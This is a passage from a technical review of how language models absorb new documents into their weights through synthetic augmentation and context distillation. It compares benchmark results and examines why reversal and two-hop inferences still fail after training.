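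| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Two rounds of reinforcement learning improved the score less than adding the word "long" to the instruction did. Rewriting the passage worked best, and questions and answers started out worst, which is the opposite of Park and colleagues' ranking. Much of this disagreement comes from the tests. Each SQuAD answer is copied from the passage, so a model mostly needs to remember what the passage says, and rewording helps with that. The questions about invented news more often require the model to apply a fact. Zweiger and colleagues' method of writing questions also lacked a separate step in which the model reasoned its way to each answer.

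SEAL has two practical weaknesses: its reward requires a set of questions about each training passage, and a model that learns one passage after another gradually forgets the earlier ones. To reduce the forgetting, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, keep the implications written by a SEAL-trained model and teach a second model to choose which of its own layers to update for each passage, with a penalty for losing earlier material. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) drops the fixed request for implications and has the model write its own instructions for generating training text. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) still includes the original recipe, with the request for implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content" and the source passage among the training texts.

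### More text, from simple prompts

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that much of this sophistication was unnecessary. They used seven fixed prompts to have a model write key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. They ran these prompts over the source thousands of times and trained on all the output. Their set-up was otherwise close to those of the earlier papers.

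For the 200 SQuAD passages, they generated 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the source. The closed-book scores at that size were:

| Generated text | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.31% |
| SEAL's implications | 74.23% |
| Paraphrases | 86.86% |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% |
| Active Reading (the model invents study strategies for each document) | 90.25% |
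| SPA's seven prompts | 91.27% |

With the passage in its prompt, the same model scored 91.38%. SPA's retained share is therefore

$$\frac{91.27-31.31}{91.38-31.31}\approx 99.8\%.$$

On SQuAD, the gap between training and prompting has nearly closed. But training on simple paraphrases already closes most of it, which suggests that the gap was largely due to poor memory of the text and that repeating the text in varied wording fixes this.

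SEAL did better than SPA when there was little generated text, but fell behind as the amount grew. Tang and colleagues traced this to repetition in SEAL's text. A compression program, which exploits repeated patterns, shrank SEAL's text about nineteenfold and SPA's only about fourfold. Rewarding the single best list for each passage had evidently taught the model to write much the same thing every time, which is harmless with five lists per passage but wasteful with thousands.

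The mix of prompts mattered less than the amount of text. With 22 million tokens, implications alone scored 85.5%, questions alone 84.7% and all seven prompts 87.7%. Implications and questions together reached 88.2%, but did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY, a test with passages of about 5,000 tokens.

SPA also came first on QuALITY, scoring 57.0% against 56.2% for EntiGraph when both used their largest datasets. EntiGraph generates text about the relations between the people and things in a document. Its score comes from its original paper, which used a stronger text generator, so the comparison does not favour SPA. On MultiHop-RAG, whose questions combine several news articles, SPA raised a Qwen model from 60.9% to 86.6% and a Llama model from 73.2% to 88.4%, a few points above the rival methods. Both models started with high scores without the articles, which suggests that many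 questions are easy to guess or concern events the models already knew about.

### Has the model learned to infer, or only learned the inferences?

The main objection to all these methods is that they may move the test answers into the training set. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) argues that augmentation "merely encourages the model to memorize reversed data rather than enhancing its reasoning abilities". Lampinen and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe their aim as better "coverage" of the training data. Chaudhry and colleagues left augmentation out of their comparison of methods on the celebrity reversals because adding the reversed facts would have leaked the test.

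As a complaint about cheating, the objection is too strong. The model writes its inferences from the source, usually before anyone shows it a test question, and a developer who wants a model to know a handbook will not mind whether it deduces an answer or remembers having deduced it. (SEAL is a partial exception, since test-like questions guide what its generator learns to write.)

The objection has more force when the number of possible inferences is large. Ninety-nine sentences, each comparing two lighthouses adjacent in height, are enough to rank a hundred lighthouses, and that ranking settles 4,950 comparisons. For a thousand lighthouses, 999 sentences settle 499,500. A model that can deduce needs only those sentences, while one that relies on coverage needs nearly all the comparisons in its training data, and as the number of lighthouses grows, no generator will have written them all.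 Someone also has to repeat the whole procedure for each new fact.

Most of the direct evidence so far favours coverage. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, training on reversals of some facts did not help models reverse others. Chaudhry and colleagues found that augmentation failed completely on new knowledge structures. The results on reversals also fit, since accuracy was far higher when the prompt for generating text included examples of reversal.

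There is some evidence for a more general ability. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early model, on basic facts and many facts inferred from them. Once the ratio of inferred to basic facts was high enough, the model answered multi-step questions by combining facts internally. This worked for a relation only if the data included enough inferences involving it, which is hard to arrange for rare relations. SPA's gains on MultiHop-RAG are weak evidence for the same ability. Its prompts require the generator to keep to the text provided, so the training data probably contained few statements linking one article to another. But the gains could also come from the model remembering each article better and combining the facts while writing its answer.

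The researchers could test this more rigorously by searching the generated text for the answer to every test question, in any wording, and scoring covered and uncovered questions separately. Even better, they could delete a random selection of the inferences before training. They would keep paraphrases of every source fact, so that a missing premise could not explain a wrong answer, and replace the deleted sentences with an equal amount of other text about the same facts. The model would have to answer without written reasoning, because otherwise it could recall the premises and work out the answer in its output. If augmentation helps only by putting answers in the training text, accuracy on the deleted inferences should be no better than after training on paraphrases alone. If it teaches the model to infer, accuracy should rise on the deleted inferences and on inferences from a second set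 of facts that the model learns later without augmentation.

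## Do inferences survive when the model is trained to match its own context-informed predictions?

After context distillation, student models can recall stated facts almost as well as a model with the source in its prompt. On questions that combine two documents, they keep about 68 to 78% of the benefit of having the documents. There is less evidence about other inferences, because many of the benchmarks test recall of information stated outright in the source.

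Unlike augmentation, which teaches the inferences that a model has written out, distillation can also teach inferences that nobody wrote. If a definition places a bridge in Bangladesh, a teacher with that definition in its context gives "Dhaka" a higher probability wherever a city name might come next. Training on the teacher's full distribution raises the student's probability of "Dhaka" there, even if the training text continues with a different word.

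### One-sentence definitions

In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) used a three-step procedure to train small models to match the predictions they made with a single sentence in context, such as "NewJeans is a South Korean girl group formed by ADOR."

1. A model reads the definition and writes five continuations of at most 40 tokens each. In one version the writer is the model that will be trained, and in another it is the much larger GPT-3.5.
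2. If a continuation doesn't mention the entity, a program puts the name in front of it.
3. Training reduces the forward KL between the student and a teacher with the definition in its prompt, but only on the tokens after the entity's name.

Before the name appears, the student lacks the information to identify which entity the sentence is about, so training on those tokens would make it predict girl groups everywhere.

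The small models' continuations were often false. GPT2-XL generated one in which NewJeans has six members and another in which it consists of two rappers. Next-token training would train the student to predict both claims. In distillation, if the teacher's only information about NewJeans is the definition, its predictions should not favour either number, so these falsehoods should do less harm.

The first test was Entity Inferences, which Onoe, Zhang and colleagues built from 85 television shows, natural disasters and invented people for *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023). Each of its 170 sentences is missing a word, which the model chooses from six to twelve candidates. Completing an "explicit" sentence requires information from the entity's definition, while an "implicit" one also requires common sense.

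| Type | From the definition | Sentence to complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Cyclone Niran struck north-eastern Australia | Cyclone Niran left widespread damage in … | Australia (not Italy or Norway) |
| Implicit | *Dracula* is a horror drama series | Dracula makes me feel … | scared (not athletic or brave) |

The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the definition | Distilled, own continuations | Distilled, GPT-3.5's continuations | Definition in the prompt |
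|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 32.9 | 62.9 | 58.2 | 65.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 34.1 | 57.7 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 60.0 |

With their own continuations, the two students' retained shares are

$$\frac{58.2-32.9}{64.1-32.9}\approx 81\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{61.8-34.1}{60.0-34.1}\approx 107\%.$$

GPT-Neo's 107% reflects a difference of three questions, with the student answering 105 correctly and the prompted model 102. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores with GPT-3.5's continuations may reflect information that was not in the definition.

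Ordinary fine-tuning also did well here, and on GPT2-XL it beat distillation from the model's own continuations. But it lowered accuracy on sentences about other entities from 32.9% to 24.1% for GPT2-XL and from 34.1% to 18.3% for GPT-Neo, whereas distillation from the models' own continuations lowered it by less than two points. Fine-tuning on text about Australia may simply make a model more likely to say "Australia".

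The benchmark is a weak test of inference. For 92 of the 170 sentences, the missing word appears in the definition. GPT2-XL's student got 99 right, so it could have gotten as few as seven of the other 78 right. Even the implicit sentences mostly require an association between a category and a typical word, such as horror and "scared".

### Real sentences from Wikipedia

The second test used 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about 153 things that first appeared in 2022 or later. Only 29 of the missing words or phrases occur in the definitions. One sentence mentions the opening of the Padma Bridge to "traffic", and the definition describes it as a road and rail bridge in Bangladesh.

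The score here is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 30, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens at each step.

| | GPT-Neo | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distilled, own continuations | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distilled, GPT-3.5's continuations | 25.3 | 7.8 |
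| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

With their own continuations, the students kept 55% and 43% of the benefit of the definition, much less than on Entity Inferences. But distillation now clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, which kept 27% for GPT-Neo and made LLaMA-2 worse.

An earlier experiment by Onoe and colleagues helps explain the difference. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo on definitions of slightly older entities. On sentences chosen because the answer appeared in the definition, fine-tuning gave half as much improvement as putting the definition in the prompt. On the general set, it gave only 12% as much. Fine-tuning mostly made the words of the definition more likely, which helps little when the answer is a different word.

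Lower perplexity on these sentences does not always mean that the student has inferred something from the definition. One sentence says that the cause of the 2022 Mosquito Fire is under "investigation". The definition describes the fire only as a large wildfire in California, so this doesn't follow from it, but it is a likely thing to read about a wildfire. Distillation also lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 37.0 to 34.5 on subjects that it should already have known, such as SpaceX and Eminem, so some of the gain may come from making old knowledge easier to use.

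Padmanabhan and colleagues also checked where the information comes from, by mixing up definitions and continuations for GPT-Neo:

| Definition the teacher reads | Text that both models predict | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | GPT-3.5's continuations about the entity | −5.7 |
| Correct | Continuations about other entities, with the correct name in front | −4.3 |
| Correct | Continuations about other entities | −2.1 |
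| Another entity's | GPT-3.5's continuations about the entity | +2.6 |

Text about unrelated things, with the right name in front of it, gave three quarters of the full improvement. Unlike the gains from augmentation, this gain can't come from test answers in the added text, so most of the information must have come from the teacher's probabilities.

The method was less effective at replacing a fact already stored in the model. When the researchers taught GPT2-XL false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the distilled model assigned the new claim a higher probability than the old one in 79% of cases, and in 68% when they reworded the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100% and 92% but did more damage to neighbouring facts.

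### Whole documents

Five continuations can't cover the many facts in a document. Kujanpää and colleagues therefore had the model write questions about each passage and trained the student on the teacher's full distributions over the answers, a method they call prompt distillation. Their recall test, Squadshifts, uses Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and the answer to every question is a phrase in the passage. They generated 30 training questions for each test question, without showing the model the test questions.

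HotpotQA is harder because its questions require facts from two paragraphs. The training questions covered one paragraph at a time, so this is a reasonable test of whether the student can go beyond what it practised. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on sampled answers | Distilled | Original model with retrieved passages | Retained share after distillation |
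|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 16.5 | 78.2 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 98% |
| Wikipedia | 61.9 | 90.2 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 94% |
| Newspaper articles | 31.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 97% |
| Reddit posts | 16.7 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 81.3 | 94% |
| HotpotQA (two paragraphs) | 43.5 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 83.5 | 75% |

On HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B retained 78% of the gain from retrieval. Its score rose from 53.0% to 73.7% after training, compared with 79.5% with retrieval. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B retained 68%. All of these shares are probably a little too high, because the search program used for retrieval sometimes missed the right passage, and a model that always had the correct passage would have scored higher.

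The student therefore keeps most of its ability to combine facts, but this ability declines more than recall does. We would expect some loss even if the student reasoned perfectly, because a two-paragraph question requires it to recall two facts. If it recalled each fact 90% of the time, independently, it would recall both only 81% of the time.

The comparison with sampled answers supports this explanation. Training on the full distribution rather than on sampled answers raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by about 5 to 7 points on the recall tests and by 4.6 on HotpotQA. If the distributions were especially good at teaching inference, the gain should have been larger on HotpotQA. They seem instead to improve recall, which then helps the model combine facts.

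HotpotQA may not measure inference from new facts. The untrained models already answered between 29% and 53% of the questions correctly, so they knew or could guess many of the answers. The students also answered in free text, which let them write down one fact before using it, and two-hop inference is much harder without that help. Training also raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 83.5% to 87.0% even when it had retrieved passages in its prompt, so some of the student's closed-book gain may come from practice in answering questions.

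The number of training questions mattered more than the size of the teacher. The 14-billion-weight student did worse on all four recall tests when a 72-billion-weight model taught it and wrote the answers than when it was its own teacher. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that the student spent its training imitating a different style. With more training questions (200 for each test question), a different question-writing model and some general instruction data, a Llama-3-8B student without documents beat the original model with retrieval on three of the four recall tests.

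### Using the document's own sentences

Writing and answering thousands of questions takes a lot of computation. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, avoid this by splitting the document. In their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), the teacher reads the document up to some point and predicts the next sentence. The student has to match those predictions without the earlier text. A program picks five such points in each document and processes them together, so each model runs only once per document.

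Suppose the note about the Corran coast continued, "Skerry Point's red tower is visible for ten miles." The teacher can deduce the colour from the note, so it gives "red" a high probability after "Skerry Point's". Training would raise the student's probability of "red" there too, which is the deduction we want. But if the sentence began "Its red tower", the student would have no name to connect with the colour. The method can also teach a deduction only where a sentence in the document lets the teacher use it.

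The tests do not show how often this happens, because they mainly measure recall. The first, Knowledge Update Playground, has 5,000 invented news-style passages that change known facts. Its 500 multiple-choice questions, according to the paper, "probe for memorization". The second uses biomedical documents and questions such as how many selenoproteins the human genome encodes.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal compared training runs that kept most of the model's earlier skills, allowing a loss of about five points each in instruction following, mathematics and coding. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were:

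| Method | Changed facts | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.3% | 73.1% |
| Distillation on generated continuations (the 2023 method) | 32.1% | 76.9% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 81.7% |

Guessing among four options would score 25% on the changed facts, and the untrained model scores lower because it tends to choose the outdated fact. DiSC scored highest of the three methods for all four models on both tests. Still, its student got more than half of the questions about changed facts wrong, which fits the earlier difficulty with the Eiffel Tower. The paper gives no scores with the passage in the prompt, so the share of in-context performance that the student retained is unknown.

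The limit on lost skills matters for inference too, since a student may learn a fact but become worse at reasoning with it. When the researchers chose fine-tuning settings only to maximise the score on changed facts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 40.9%, but its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 49.9% to 24.5%. The DiSC student in the table still got 44.3% of those problems right. Across tasks, fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the model had gained after pretraining, when its developers trained it to follow instructions and solve problems.

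### A teacher that also sees the answer

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens in all, and had GPT-5 write questions with answers. They trained the student, Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy, and gave the teacher GPT-5's answer as well as the article in its prompt. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training but changes less abruptly than the student.

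The test included ordinary questions, such as which regions the Myanmar earthquake affected, and "indirect" ones that do not name the event, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?"

| Method | Ordinary questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on GPT-5's answers | 80% | 80% |
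| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The retained share is 98% in both columns. The gap between distillation and training on GPT-5's answers is twice as large for indirect questions, which suggests that distillation makes the facts easier to use when the question gives fewer clues.

Answering the example indirect question takes more than reciting a sentence. A model must recall several disasters without seeing their names and judge from what it knows which ones led to a call for aid. But the student had just trained on questions about a small group of disasters, all from 2025, so the date alone might have been enough for it to recall them. The result is better evidence that the student can find facts without an exact cue than that it can reason from them.

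GPT-5's answers also account for part of the success. On the ordinary questions, the student got 89% right when its teacher saw both the article and GPT-5's answer, but only 75% when the teacher saw the article alone. That 75% is a retained share of 82%, and it is below the 80% accuracy from training directly on GPT-5's answers. A teacher that sees only the article has to find the relevant passage and work out a complete answer, and the student learns to leave out whatever the teacher leaves out. In Shenfeld and colleagues' best version, GPT-5, a much stronger model, had already found the passage and worked out the answer.

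The student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." although it had no text, because it was copying a teacher that did. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training largely fixed this. The researchers also found that forward KL worked best in practice, although their theory called for reverse KL. Using forward KL may be why they could teach facts with on-policy training when Tang and Yang, who used reverse KL, had little success.

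### Predicting the change in weights

All of these methods need a new round of training for every document or collection. Charakorn and colleagues replaced that training with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. In their system, Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork takes as input the internal activations of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, as it processes a document, and produces an adapter for that model. The adapter should have the same effect as distilling the document.

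The hypernetwork was trained on about 3.2 million passages with questions. The student is Gemma with the predicted adapter. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to bring the student's predictions closer to the teacher's, while Gemma's own weights stay fixed. After training, processing a new document takes well under a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for ordinary distillation in the same tests.

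The system divides documents longer than 8,000 tokens into chunks, produces an adapter for each, and joins the adapters. This works very well for simple recall. In a test of recalling a four-digit number hidden in a long text, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the training texts for that test had at most 256. But the hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so no part of the joined adapter can already contain a conclusion that depends on facts from different chunks. The model has to combine those facts when it answers.

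The following table compares the adapted model's ROUGE-L score with that of the original model reading the document. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's words and their order match a reference answer.

| Benchmark | What the questions require | Original model with the document | Adapted model, as a share of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Finding a phrase in a passage | 0.87 | 81% |
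| DROP | Reasoning about details, such as counting or arithmetic | 0.45 | 66% |
| ROPES | Applying background knowledge to a new situation | 0.75 | 91% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Combining facts from several articles | 0.34 | 86% |
| MultiFieldQA | Answering questions about long documents | 0.39 | 48% |
| QASPER | Answering questions about research papers | 0.38 | 53% |

Relative to the original model, the adapted model did better on questions that combine articles than on finding a phrase, so the results don't simply show recall surviving and inference failing. But the 86% on 2WikiMultihopQA is relative to a low baseline. The original model scored only 0.34 with the documents in its prompt, so it gave the adapted model few correct multi-hop answers to learn from, and the adapted model scored about 0.29.

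These percentages also differ from retained shares, because they do not subtract what the model could do without the document. On SQuAD, the original model's answers contained 88.6% of the reference words with the passage and 18.5% without it, and the adapted model's contained 74%. Dividing 74 by 88.6 gives 84%, but subtracting 18.5 from both numbers first gives a retained share of 79%. The correction could be much larger on 2WikiMultihopQA. For example, if the untrained model scored 0.20 without the documents, the retained share would be 65%.

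Ordinary distillation did worse than the hypernetwork when it had few questions to train on. With 25 generated questions per document, it reached 75% of the prompted score on 2WikiMultihopQA. It reached 90% when Charakorn and colleagues distilled the teacher's answer to the test question itself, but that student only had to learn the one answer it would be tested on. On a hundred SQuAD passages, increasing the number of generated questions from 20 to 100 raised ordinary distillation's score from 51% to 65%. These scores are far below prompt distillation's, probably in part because the adapters were much smaller. Their rank, which sets the number of adjustable weights, was 8, while Kujanpää and colleagues used 512 or 1,024. Doubling the rank of the hypernetwork's adapters to 16 raised its SQuAD score from 81% to 90% and its DROP score from 66% to 71%.

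The hypernetwork can also make a model worse at answering questions unrelated to the stored text. When Charakorn and colleagues stored the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked unrelated SQuAD questions, the adapted model scored 0.10, half of what the original model scored with that sentence in its prompt. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. They suggest that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the stored text, because its training data contained only relevant questions. If so, the adapted model would have trouble drawing inferences that combine a new document with information already in its weights.

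A wrong answer to a multi-hop question can mean that the adapter lacks one of the facts, or that it holds both and the model fails to use them. RoDeL (Yan et al., November 2026) trains the writing and reading of such a memory separately. This is sensible, because improving one won't fix a failure in the other.

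## Which deductions still fail once the facts are in the weights?

Three kinds of deduction often fail after training, even in models that recall the facts well: strict reversals, two-hop inferences made without written steps, and conclusions about a category when the model has learned only one fact about it. Writing out the reasoning can overcome much of the difficulty with the last two. It only partly helps with strict reversals, because the question starts from the part of the fact that doesn't trigger recall of the rest.

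### Strict and non-strict reversals

"A is B" and "B is A" are convenient labels, but the second does not always follow from the first. "John is tall" does not imply "tall is John". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a reversal through the relation between A and B. The model learns that A has some relation to B, and is then given B and the inverse relation and asked for A. If the invented note about the Corran coast says "Mara Tolland keeps Skerry Point", a valid reverse question is "Who keeps Skerry Point?"

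This reversal is strict if no other trained facts lead to the answer. Suppose two more documents say "Skerry Point has the coast's only brass lamp" and "The coast's only brass lamp is in the care of Mara Tolland." The model can then go from Skerry Point to the lamp and from the lamp to Mara Tolland, using each sentence in the order it learned it. This makes the reversal non-strict, and a model may answer correctly without being able to reverse a fact.

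### Why training in one direction leaves the other alone

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out how training changes the weights of two models that are simple enough for proofs. In its most basic form, the simpler one is a square table of scores. It has a row for each token the model can read and a column for each token it can predict next, and a higher score means a higher probability. When the model trains on token x followed by token y, every score in row x changes:

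$$\Theta_{x,v}\;\leftarrow\;\Theta_{x,v}+\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y]-p(v\mid x)\big)$$

Here η is the step size and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The bracket is the target value, 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, minus the model's current probability for v. No other row changes.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with all scores at zero, so that every token has a probability of 25%. The model trains once on "Mara" followed by "Skerry", with a step size of 1. In Mara's row, the score for "Skerry" rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25. The probability of "Skerry" after "Mara" is now

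$$\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75}+3e^{-0.25}}\approx 48\%.$$

The probability of "Mara" after "Skerry" depends on Skerry's row and is still 25%. A thousand more repetitions would bring the probability of "Skerry" after "Mara" close to 100%, but the reverse probability would stay at 25%.

In a real model the tokens' internal representations overlap, so training on one token has some effect on others. Zhu and colleagues prove that this effect is too small to help when the representations are random and have enough dimensions. They also prove a version for a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one layer, trained on three-token sentences. The probability of the trained continuation approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer stays no higher than a blind guess, which is one divided by the vocabulary size. Including many other pairs in both directions in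 the training data doesn't change this, because those pairs change their own rows.

The proofs cover tiny models in which each name is a single token, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture. It saw 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 60 missing reversals. As predicted, its scores were large from the first token to the second and close to zero in the other direction. This account fits well with Berglund and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

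One could design a loss that always strengthens both directions, but it would teach the model "tall is John" as well.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested more directly which training signal a reversal needs. They used masked training, in which the model learns to restore a hidden part of a sentence. When the hidden part is the name, the model has to predict it from the description. On the fictional celebrities, this raised Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on the missing reversals from near zero to 45.0%, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. When the researchers repeated the training but hid only the relation or the description, never the name, accuracy fell to 0% for both models. The same happened on the nonsense comparisons.

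Even the successful models don't seem to have learned a single fact that they can use in both directions. The internal states that produce a fact and its reverse were far apart. For Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step between two states led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that masked training stores the reverse as a separate entry, although they can't rule out a more complicated link between the two.

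### What this predicts for a distilled student

Context distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the text's actual next token, but it still adjusts the student only at the positions where the two models make predictions. Suppose the context is "Mara Tolland keeps Skerry Point", and every training question asks about Mara by name, such as "What is Mara Tolland's job?" or "Which lighthouse does Mara Tolland keep?" The teacher answers "She keeps Skerry Point." The loss compares the models' predictions for "keeps", "Skerry" and "Point", each time after text that contains her name. If the teacher's answer repeats the name, the loss covers that too, but the student can reduce it by copying the name from the question.

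Now ask "Who keeps Skerry Point?" The teacher, with the note in its prompt, gives "Mara" a probability of 0.9, say, and the student gives it 0.001. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the forward KL at this position is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999}\approx 5.9\ \text{nats}.$$

None of this counts towards the training loss, because the question isn't in the training set. The student could reach zero loss on every training question and still be 5.9 nats from the teacher on this one.

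The full distribution helps only if some training text brings the student to a point where the answer should come next. A request such as "Tell me about Skerry Point" might do this, since the teacher would give "Mara" a high probability after "Its keeper is", but more questions that start from Mara would not. Similarly, *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that in ordinary training, paraphrases of "A is B" don't remove the reversal curse, and only text that reverses all or part of the sentence helps. The reversed text also has to keep the name intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversing the training text word by word or token by token improved results on the reverse tasks by only 2 to 3%.

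In practice, a model that writes questions about the note would probably include "Who keeps Skerry Point?" eventually. The student would then answer correctly because it had trained on the answer, much as with augmentation. So a high score on reverse questions after distillation is weak evidence of deduction unless the researchers know which direction the training questions covered.

There seems to be no published test of strict reversals after training on a teacher's full distributions, so the prediction is an inference from related training methods. Hao and colleagues distilled invented facts of the form "X's R is Y" into Qwen3-4B, using made-up words for X and Y that each occur in only one fact, but every question took the form "What is X's R?" Asking the same students "Whose R is Y?" would provide the missing test.

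The nearest evidence comes from *Distilling Directional Verification*, in which Seo and Lim (2026) trained small students to name a person's child, using real facts from Wikidata. The training data included many statements that ran from child to parent. Students that received no parent-to-child answers named a correct child less than 3% of the time, even when they trained by filling in blanks in any order. Students that did receive such answers reproduced more than 97% of them, after a program matched each output to the most similar name on a list. This is not context distillation, since the teachers had no document to read and passed on single answers instead of probabilities. But as the theory predicts, the students hardly learned the reverse direction unless the training data supplied it.

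### Two facts learned apart

The table of scores also explains why two-hop inference can fail. Training on "A leads to B" changes row A, and training on "B leads to C" changes row B. Neither raises the score of C in row A, so C gets no advantage when the model has to answer immediately. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their one-layer transformer and call it intransitivity. If the model first writes B, it can then use row B to predict C.

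*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates the difference between reasoning in writing and reasoning internally by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model can write that she was born in 1989 and then recall that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. If it has to give the name immediately, it must combine the two facts internally.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this on facts that no model could already know. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts were always in separate documents, and each fact was paraphrased thirty times. For practice, the training data also included two-hop questions about other people, answered both with and without written steps. The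 models answered new two-hop questions with high accuracy when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was 0%, and they gave the right answer no more probability than an answer to a different question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to help the models chain facts. A transformer processes text in layers, so it can only chain two facts if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer than the second. One intervention forced the facts into layers in the right order, and the other added a loss that pushed the model to represent the linking name, "Hay", internally. Neither changed the results on questions outside the training data.

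The models did better when the facts appeared together. Llama answered some of the questions without written steps if both facts had been in the same training document, or if both were in its prompt among ten unrelated pairs. When the facts shared a training document, the model may not have been combining them. "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text, so training teaches the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". Putting facts about three other families between the two sentences lowered accuracy, and putting facts about ten there reduced it to chance.

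A model can also combine a new fact with an old one. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts that involved something real, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that required both facts, such as what year her favourite language was released. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly if it had always combined the facts it could recall. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered roughly 20% correctly.

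It is unclear why two new facts are so much harder to combine than a new fact and an old one. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on the fact about Russ teaches the model to output "Hay", but in an internal form unsuitable for looking up where Hay was born. They admit that differences between old and newly trained facts don't fully explain why combining one of each works.

Newer models are much better at chaining facts from their original training without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions like which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% when the question was followed by meaningless filler text, which apparently gives the model more computation. Gemini scored 34% on three-hop questions,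 and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores are a little uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch its reasoning off and had to discard answers that came with visible reasoning. The models already knew all these facts, so the results don't show whether current models can also chain two facts that they learned separately through fine-tuning or distillation.

For distillation, the layout of the questions probably matters as much here as it does for reversals. Kujanpää and colleagues' student models combined facts from separate paragraphs fairly well, but they could write out the first fact before using it. Kujanpää and colleagues point out that developers could also distill questions that span several documents. That would train the student on the links between facts, but again only on the links that someone thought to ask about.

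The style of the training answers may also matter. When Balesni and colleagues removed the examples with written steps from the training data, Llama still recalled the individual facts but became significantly worse at two-hop questions, even when it was allowed to reason in writing. A student distilled only on short answers might also lose some of its ability to answer two-hop questions.

### A category known by one fact

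Suppose the training documents mention "talvins" only once, to say that a talvin is a type of grud. Other documents say that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. ("Grud", "abme" and "rony" are Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense words for "dog", "mammal" and "warm-blooded".) It follows that talvins are rony, but the model has to make three hops to deduce this, from talvins to gruds to abmes to rony.

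Everything else about talvins also depends on that single sentence, so the model can't infer their properties from other shared features. This helps explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to answer without written reasoning, did poorly on such categories even with the documents in its prompt. A teacher model that is allowed to reason before answering can pass more of these deductions on to the student.

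### Training a model to search its memory in writing

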